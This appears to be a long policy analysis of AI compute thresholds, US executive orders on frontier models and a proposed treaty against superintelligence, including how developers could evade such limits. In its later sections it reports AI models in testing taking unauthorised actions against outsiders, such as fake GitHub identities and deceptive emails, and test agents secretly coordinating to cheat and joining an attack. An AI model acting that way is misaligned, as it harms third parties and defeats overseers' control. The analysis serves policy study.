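Much of the concern in Washington about open models is about Chinese ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them, since it relies on companies that want the American government's goodwill. That explains why the framework would not reach Moonshot, but not why it should exclude an American company that planned to publish the weights of a very capable model. Such a company could hand over the weights for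 30 days as easily as a closed developer could, and it could never take them back once they were published.

How much the exclusion of open models matters depends on how far they trail closed ones. The Institute found that on cyber tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It also judged with its American counterpart that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models. If a similar lag holds, defenders with early access to a covered model have several months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equally capable open model. The framework can therefore give defenders a head start without covering open models, but it only delays the spread of dangerous abilities. The Institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent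 jumps.

Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers also fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

### A threshold nobody can look up

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a secret threshold, unlike a published compute figure, may leave developers unsure in advance whether it covers their model. The firm adds that the public never gets to comment on the criteria, although federal agencies usually allow comment when they set standards. Foreign developers have an extra problem because they would have to submit their models to an American spy agency.

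The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but two are plausible. A developer who had the test questions could train a model to pass or fail them, and adversaries could learn from a detailed hacking test which weaknesses the NSA knows about. These are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide the general level of ability that counts, and they barely apply to the framework, which sets out procedures. Britain's Institute publishes what its networks are like, how many attempts it made and what it got wrong, while keeping the solutions secret.

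Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to check either. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, which don't exist now. The proposal would catch technical errors but do less about political pressure, since these centres work under contract to the Department of Defense.

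Other critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the order, the directive that took Anthropic's models offline ten days later, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. Conner concedes that no single step creates such a system. But after the directive, a company could see what might happen if it refused the government. Conner adds that a secret list of trusted partners could favour one political party before an election, but does not allege that this has happened.

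An export control directive does not contradict the order's text, because section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The administration therefore has a correct formal defence against the charge that it broke its own promise, but that defence matters little to a developer, who will consider every power the government has when deciding whether to cooperate. OpenAI called its limited release voluntary, and it may have been, but the company decided on it two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor to take two models offline.

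The objections come from several political directions. J. Benton Heath, a law professor, argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to avoid ordinary rulemaking. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. By late June some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Some of them had earlier fought hard against a reporting rule with a public numerical threshold.

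*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the British tests, which depend on developers' cooperation.

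### One ability instead of generality

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers in the definition | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, evading human control, and others | Hacking |
| Generality | Broad training data and a wide range of uses | Not required |
| Working trigger | 10^26 operations | Classified test of cyber ability |
| Can a developer know before training? | Yes | Only by guessing at the test result |
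| What the developer must do | Report to Commerce | Nothing |

In the newer order, the definition and the trigger both concern the ability to hack, which removes the mismatch between them that weakened the older order. A small, efficient model that attacks networks well would therefore qualify regardless of its training compute.

The drawback is that the order covers only cyber risk. The hypothetical model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent met the 2023 definition, but it does not meet the 2026 one unless it is also good at hacking. The new definition would include a narrow program that could only break into computers, yet exclude a system that outperformed scientists in every field if its cyber skills were poor.

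That last system may be unlikely. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Taking over a network requires planning, persistence and recovery from mistakes, which are useful in most other work. For now, a high cyber score is decent evidence that a model is generally able, and perhaps better evidence than training compute. The connection could weaken if developers removed hacking skill from their public models or built specialised hacking models.

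Loss of control is a bigger omission, because a cyber test measures what a model can do when told to attack and doesn't show what it will do without that instruction. Nolan reports that during the Institute's own tests in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The models created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. The Institute had given them internet access and turned off some safeguards, but it had not told them to attack outsiders. It traced the actions to a few connected behaviours but didn't fully understand why the models had left their assigned targets.

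The order does not require the NSA to measure that tendency. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider move from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to AI security. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump issued three days after the order, does require the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The public scheme for frontier models has no equivalent requirement.

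## A proposed treaty that uses compute limits to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty mainly because of the risk of losing control of AI, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until developers know how to build it safely. They concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

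Before MIRI's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium aimed at AI that outperforms human reasoning, and listed AGI as one name for such AI. MIRI's draft is far more detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

### A definition and a presumption

Article II defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognition that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Like AGI, superintelligence can't be tested for before training, so under the article the coalition will presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the draft's training limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence.

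The proposed treaty uses compute as a legal stand-in for superintelligence more openly than Executive Order 14110 or the AI Act does. Unlike the AI Act, it gives developers no procedure for rebutting its compute-based presumption, although governments can dispute an alleged violation. The consequences are also much more severe. Under Article XII, a member state could respond to a prohibited project with sabotage or a military strike on the hardware, as a last resort and subject to later review.

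### The limits

| Line (FLOP) | What applies above it | Chip rental to reach it, at Jack Clark's 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | The developer must report the run in advance and get approval | $7,000 |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models | $69,000 |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training | $690,000 |

For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the coalition's technical body and use only approved training methods. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to agree in writing before training began. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities.

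The 10^23 FLOP limit covers "post-training", which the draft defines to include any training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but think governments could prevent large improvements to them. The company in Lyon that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B used about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would not need permission, but it would break the ban if it trained the model on more than about 41 billion tokens.

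The draft treaty would prohibit anyone from training the hypothetical nerve-agent model, although its training compute of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is below every American threshold. If the model already existed, people could keep using it, because the draft is meant to stop new abilities from appearing. The carmaker's driving model, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would need one of the exemptions that the technical body can grant for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

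### Why the ban starts below models already in use

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the proposed ban's threshold, yet MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes even the much larger frontier models of the time as not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

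The figure is low mainly because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. The scaling laws predict a model's error at guessing the next token, but there is no reliable way to predict from that error whether the model will have an ability such as doing AI research without help. The laws also assume that training methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

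There were also signs in 2025 that models might soon become dangerous. The companies were unsure whether their models could help novices make weapons, and OpenAI was planning an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI is especially worried about automated researchers because they could find better training methods and make any compute limit obsolete. It thinks the danger probably begins somewhere above the best existing models, but it can't tell how far above, so it would keep new models below them as a precaution.

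The remaining reason is delay. MIRI imagined that the agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and during that time developers would learn to do more with the same compute. Suppose that efficiency triples each year, the historical rate that the draft uses. After *t* years, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^24 × 3^*t* at the start:

- after one year, 3 × 10^24, or about the compute of DeepSeek-V3
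- after two years, 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold
- after three years, 2.7 × 10^25, more than the rumoured figure for GPT-4

A ban that starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold would therefore, after three years, allow models as capable as those that today take almost three times the EU's threshold to train. To keep the most capable permitted models at the same level, the coalition would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22. The head of the technical body could make this cut immediately in an emergency, but it would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

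Algorithmic efficiency may grow much faster than threefold a year. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher expects roughly a twentyfold gain over the following year. At that pace, efficiency would grow 8,000-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. No safety margin chosen in advance could absorb that, so Article VIII also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. These restrictions are meant to stop efficiency from growing. If prohibited research continued anyway, the compute limit would weaken every year.

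### What a ban needs that a reporting rule does not

Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher than the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. Much of the gap exists because the order required developers to report large training runs, while the treaty would prohibit them.

Suppose developers want to train 100 models using between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and one of them would be catastrophic, but nobody can tell which. If a government only requires reports above 10^24 FLOP, it receives 99 unnecessary reports, which means a modest amount of extra paperwork. A ban on training above that threshold would prevent 99 harmless models from being built, some of which might have been very useful.

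Raising either threshold to 10^25 would eliminate the false alarms but miss the dangerous model. For the reporting rule, that mistake may be recoverable, because officials can learn about the model some other way, lower the threshold and ask for reports on the next one. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why a ban could not be corrected this way once the model had been trained. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a handful can run it. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

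If false alarms do little harm, that alone would justify a low reporting threshold, and MIRI's draft treaty sets its reporting threshold at one hundredth of the compute level it bans. MIRI's ban has to work the first time, whereas the Biden administration could accept missing some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. But the question was about AI that outperforms people at every task. An expert could give that answer and still think that a model of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is almost certainly harmless. The survey therefore supports stopping at some point but gives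 little help in choosing the threshold. The fog comparison has a similar weakness, because a driver who brakes loses a few seconds, while Scher and colleagues admit that their halt would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Some models have used more than a hundred times the proposed limit without causing a catastrophe. This is evidence against a limit as low as 10^24, but it is weakened by the possibility that better methods could make a future model of the same size much more capable. These models also create a problem for the plan. Barnett would let people keep running existing models on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous, and counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a dangerous successor. In 2025, MIRI noted anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up development inside the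 companies. If a model already in use meets Barnett's definition, a limit on training comes too late, and governments would also have to monitor how people use finished models, which Barnett considers much harder.

### The cost to ordinary research

At Clark's prices, a training run that costs $7,000 would be large enough for the United States and China, two foreign-policy rivals, to inspect a laboratory's code. Many university groups can afford such a run. The largest versions of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 each took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so their developers would have needed an exemption from the ban. Either country could have vetoed the exemption.

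Scher and colleagues reply that most uses of AI would continue. People could keep using existing models, owners could keep their chips and access them remotely, and the draft encourages research on particular applications such as drug discovery. This addresses the biologist's concerns better than those of the machine-learning researcher, whose ordinary work is to make general models more efficient. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, calling research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on compute alone would let AI advance through better algorithms.

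### Finding the chips

Barnett says a training limit can work only if dangerous models need clusters large enough to monitor and anything people can train below the limit is safe. Growing efficiency threatens both conditions, and hidden chips threaten the first even if efficiency doesn't improve.

The draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Under optimistic assumptions, a small group with 16 H100s could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP undetected in about a week, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

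A government could hide far more than 16 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that outsiders can mostly detect unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice. On the same assumptions about speed, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours.

MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips, and that a higher limit would be easier to enforce because larger projects are more conspicuous. It chose the lower limit anyway because it gives more weight to the danger than to convenience. To detect violations, its proposal relies on sales records from a very concentrated chip industry, national intelligence agencies, whistleblower protections, and short-notice inspections. The inspections look weakest in the United States and China, where they matter most. Those two countries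 are the first members of the Executive Council, which must approve each inspection by consensus, so either could block a search of its own territory. A refusal would alarm the other country but wouldn't reveal what was in the building.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a political objection that goes further. A critic named Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of the world's networked computers. MIRI answers that training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips made in very few factories. That is true for now, but Barnett warns that it may change.

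### Many small runs

A developer might also stay under a limit by splitting a training run into smaller jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis in which training BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. MIRI's draft guards against this better than a rule that relies on customers' reports, because inspectors would check what the chips in each declared facility were doing.

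The limits apply to each "training run", but the draft does not state whether successive runs on one model add up. If they don't, a developer could improve an old model in a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, none of which needs approval, for a total nine times the post-training limit. Counting all the training a model has ever received would fix this in theory.

Distributed training is harder to deal with. The developer places small groups of chips in many buildings, each below the registration limit, and links them over the internet. The draft treaty already forbade this, but an owner whose site was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger operation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposed capping the memory in each unregistered cluster as well as its speed. That would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale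 model and require five times as many sites. With tens of thousands of sites to maintain, a technician would probably reveal the operation.

MIRI's later research gives less reason to think that cost would prevent evasion. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers reports that Robi Rahman found, in a simulation, that less than $4 billion of hardware in small, unregistered groups could exceed 10^26 FLOP. A government could afford that, so Rahman concludes that compute rules also need chip tracking and whistleblower programmes.

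Breaking the 10^24 limit would take about a hundred sites instead of tens of thousands, and the developer would have far fewer people to keep quiet. A hundred groups of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million and could reach the limit in a week if exchanging data didn't slow them down, though it would somewhat. MIRI can reply that it set the limit low so that a small violation would not be fatal. But a small violation is safe only if danger begins well above 10^24, and MIRI says nobody knows where it begins.

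## DeepSeek, reasoning models and capability gained with less training compute

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but only about a third of the EU's threshold and less than a twenty-fifth of the American one. R1 still scored about as high on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities as Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, two American models released the following month that each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute.

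### Similar scores at very different compute

The index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which puts each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
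| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The scores have margins of error of several points, so R1, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are effectively tied. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The comparison with GPT-4.5 also favours R1, because DeepSeek trained R1 to reason step by step, which helps most on maths and coding tests. But these errors are too small to explain a hundredfold difference in compute. R1 also clearly beat Llama 3.1 405B, which used eleven times as much compute by Meta's figure. A year later, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Grok 4 with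 about 1/86 of the compute and was also under the EU's threshold.

Part of the explanation is a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. The 6ND formula counts only the parameters in use. An earlier Moonshot model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion on each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13, or 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with a trillion parameters would have taken 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP on the same text, just below the American threshold.

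Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that 104 billion of them are active on each token. If Moonshot used as much text as for Kimi K2, pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Moonshot probably used more text for a model of this size, which would put K3 above that threshold. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have required 160 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably below it.

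K3 came close to the best closed models at release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark and second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of knowledge work by agents. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that only ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The benchmarks K3 did well on don't measure those capabilities, and British and American government testers still judged it to be behind the leading US models.

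In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind analysed why training compute had become a weaker guide to a model's ability. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably produced a better model. The writers identify three problems with counting compute that way now. First, an operation used in reasoning training can add far more ability than one used in pre-training. Second, the usual count leaves out some of the computation developers use, such as when they use a larger model to train a smaller one. Third, the abilities of a model in use depend on its tools and on how much computation it is allowed for each answer.

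### Better algorithms and data

Even without any of these changes, the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. Researchers can measure how fast by picking a benchmark score and tracking the least compute any model has needed to reach it. MIRI did this for models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, compared with about three in an older study of pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

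That is a very wide range for anyone setting a threshold. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute required falls twofold a year, a developer could reproduce the ability with 10^25 FLOP after 3.3 years. At tenfold a year it would take one year, and at fiftyfold about seven months.

The estimates vary so much partly because few models have both a reliable compute figure and comparable test scores. Some fits imply that the compute requirement falls 30,000-fold a year, which is implausible. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, shows how this happens. It came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scored four points higher with less than a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek was probably already more efficient than Meta, but treating the difference between the two models as a trend would imply a gain of about 300-fold a year.

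How well a compute threshold works also depends on where the efficiency gains come from. Some gains grow with the size of the training run. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These gains favour the companies with the most compute and would leave a threshold fairly effective. But Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data, including text written by other models, which can also benefit small developers.

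### Training a model to reason

In reasoning training, a developer gives a pre-trained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths exercises and programming tasks. The model writes many attempts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024.

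Epoch AI believes that o1 was a version of GPT-4o with added reasoning training, which probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On hard competition maths, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. R1-Zero, an experimental model related to R1, improved even more, from 10% to 71% on a difficult American maths exam, during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training.

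Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared these gains with ordinary scaling by estimating how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Using a curve fitted to pre-training compute and benchmark scores in one family of models, it estimated about nine times as much on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold, with a central value of about tenfold. Roughly half the gain came from the training and half from longer reasoning before answering.

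The gain is uneven, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, including a test of guessing a photograph's location. Reasoning training seems to work best on tasks where a computer can easily check success. Hacking is one such task because a program can check whether an attack worked, while the persuasiveness of propaganda is much harder to score. If that pattern holds, a compute threshold will underestimate some dangers much more than others.

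GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the compute, so a compute threshold set between the two would cover only the lower-scoring model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the difference with rough costs. GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With new post-training methods, the same $2 million could deliver the same overall performance on top of only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model, which became GPT-5, because applying them at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could manage while competitors were gaining on it.

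If Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-4.5 exceeds the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws and the much stronger GPT-5 does not. The figure for GPT-4.5 is fairly reliable, because Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and even the low ends of both ranges give 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP under the assumptions Jack Clark used for his cost estimates. The figure for GPT-5 is much less certain, but GPT-5 would exceed the threshold only if the true amount were more than 50% above the estimate.

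This gap may shrink by itself. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, a pace that can't last once reasoning makes up most of the training compute. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 6 × 10^24 for reasoning, for a total of 6.6 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. If its next model uses the same amount for pre-training but ten times as much for reasoning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the model is covered.

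### Spending more on each answer

A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by collecting many answers and keeping the best. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on a request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point, but in maths and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual computation can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

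Pistillo and Villalobos suspect that the cost will discourage companies from using this to stay under a threshold. That is plausible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but not for someone who wants a few very good answers. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates, or 2 × 10^14 for a 1,000-token answer. A thousand times that is 2 × 10^17, which would cost about 14 cents at Clark's 2024 prices. Chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training one, but even at a tenth of the efficiency the price would be $1.40.

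### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In the strict sense, the student copies the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. People now also use the word for training on text the teacher generated, which needs only ordinary access to the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example of the strict method, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the compute.

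DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares them on the same maths exam, where R1 scored 79.8%. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI adds that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for distillation. By the 6ND formula, training the 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $530 of chip time at Clark's prices. That is 1/4,500 of the compute Alibaba used to train the original, far less than the one-third that would make someone the provider of a modified model under EU guidelines.

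The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models is growing, though much of it comes from their competitors and the US government. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) cites a report by the National Security Agency and others that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. It also cites Anthropic's claim that another Chinese company, Zhipu, distilled the cyber capabilities of several frontier models while developing GLM-5.3. In the paper's own tests, Claude Fable 5.2 had to identify which developer's model wrote each text. It was usually right about Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, but attributed nearly every Kimi K3 text to Claude. This supports the report about K3, although a shared style doesn't show how much ability Moonshot copied.

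Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities, and distilled models may do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work. The compute savings can be much larger for someone who wants only one narrow skill, which is important for a law about weapons or hacking.

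### Tools and many copies

Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files, databases and other programs, which makes it much better at programming without any further training. OpenAI's o3 also did much better on tests when it could use tools. A threshold based on training compute applies to a model in the same way whether or not it has tools.

The number of copies matters too, as OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face showed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July 2026 incident for the evaluation group METR, working partly inside OpenAI. OpenAI had meant its test agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work of cheating on the test. About 700 joined the attack. Some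 agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

The investigation did not compare the group with a single agent that had the same total computation, so it can't show how much of the danger came from cooperation and how much from the amount of work. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the transcripts. But either explanation is a problem for a training-compute threshold, because a model's training compute is the same whether one copy is running or a thousand.

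A limit on computing clusters would not solve this. For example, 1,200 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second, would together perform about 1.2 × 10^16 operations a second, which is about 1/8,000 of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110.

### What each law counts

California's SB 53 stands here for the state laws, since New York's and Illinois's are similar.

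| Source of ability | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | No | No | No |
| Reasoning training | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Generating training text with a model | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Longer reasoning per answer | No | No | No |
| Tools and number of copies | No | No | No |

It is unclear whether the 2023 order counts compute used for reasoning training toward its threshold. Epoch AI reads the order as adding pre-training and post-training compute together, while Pistillo and Villalobos think the text leaves unclear whether fine-tuning counts. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have settled the question by counting reasoning training.

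Another unclear case is the reward model, a separate model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning when a simple check isn't enough. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI says regulators don't count the compute that goes into them. This claim seems too strong for the EU, because Recital 111 covers all "activities and methods" intended to enhance a model before deployment and lists pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning only as examples.

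Counting the compute that a teacher model uses to generate training text makes little difference. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP to generate 100 billion tokens, which is 0.2% of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI suggests that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained about that many tokens from Claude. Most of the text's value comes from the teacher's own training, which the EU guidelines leave out.

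The last row has a partial exception. The European Commission can consider tools and autonomy when it designates a model that falls below the threshold, but the AI Act does not specify how many copies are too many.

### Proposed repairs

Before SB 53 existed, Pistillo and Villalobos studied the 2023 order, the AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047, looking for legal ways to build a stronger model without crossing a threshold. One way not described above is model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to an existing model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained.

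| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No estimate | In the US, add it to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about tenfold | Cover the student whenever the teacher is above the threshold, or make the threshold ten times lower |
| Model expansion | 20–76% | Halve the threshold, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious |
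| Extra computation per answer | About a hundredfold | Add the training compute that it replaces |

The 15% rule is meant to separate real retraining from the small adjustments made by thousands of hobbyists. Pistillo and Villalobos calculated that a developer must increase a model's training compute by 14.4% to reduce its loss by 2%, the smallest change researchers can detect reliably, and rounded that up. This logic fits older kinds of fine-tuning, which mostly adjusted abilities a model already had. But o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the original compute, so the rule would not have covered the step that raised its science score from 48% to 77%. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting reinforcement learning whatever its size.

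A lower threshold for reused models would have covered DeepSeek-R1 in Europe. DeepSeek partly distilled V3, R1's base model, from an earlier version of R1, so the relevant threshold would have been 10^24 FLOP. However, most leading developers now train on text written by other models, so the lower threshold could end up applying to nearly all of them. Regulators could instead cover every model distilled from a large one, but they would need to know which model it was distilled from, and a company that copied a rival's model against the rival's wishes is unlikely to tell them.

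The fix for extra computation per answer is the hardest to apply, because users often decide how much computation to use, and with an open-weight model nobody else may know the amount. The conversion is also easy to get wrong. Pistillo and Villalobos give an example in which computation per request rises from 10^11 to 10^15 operations, but they treat this 10,000-fold increase as a thousandfold one.

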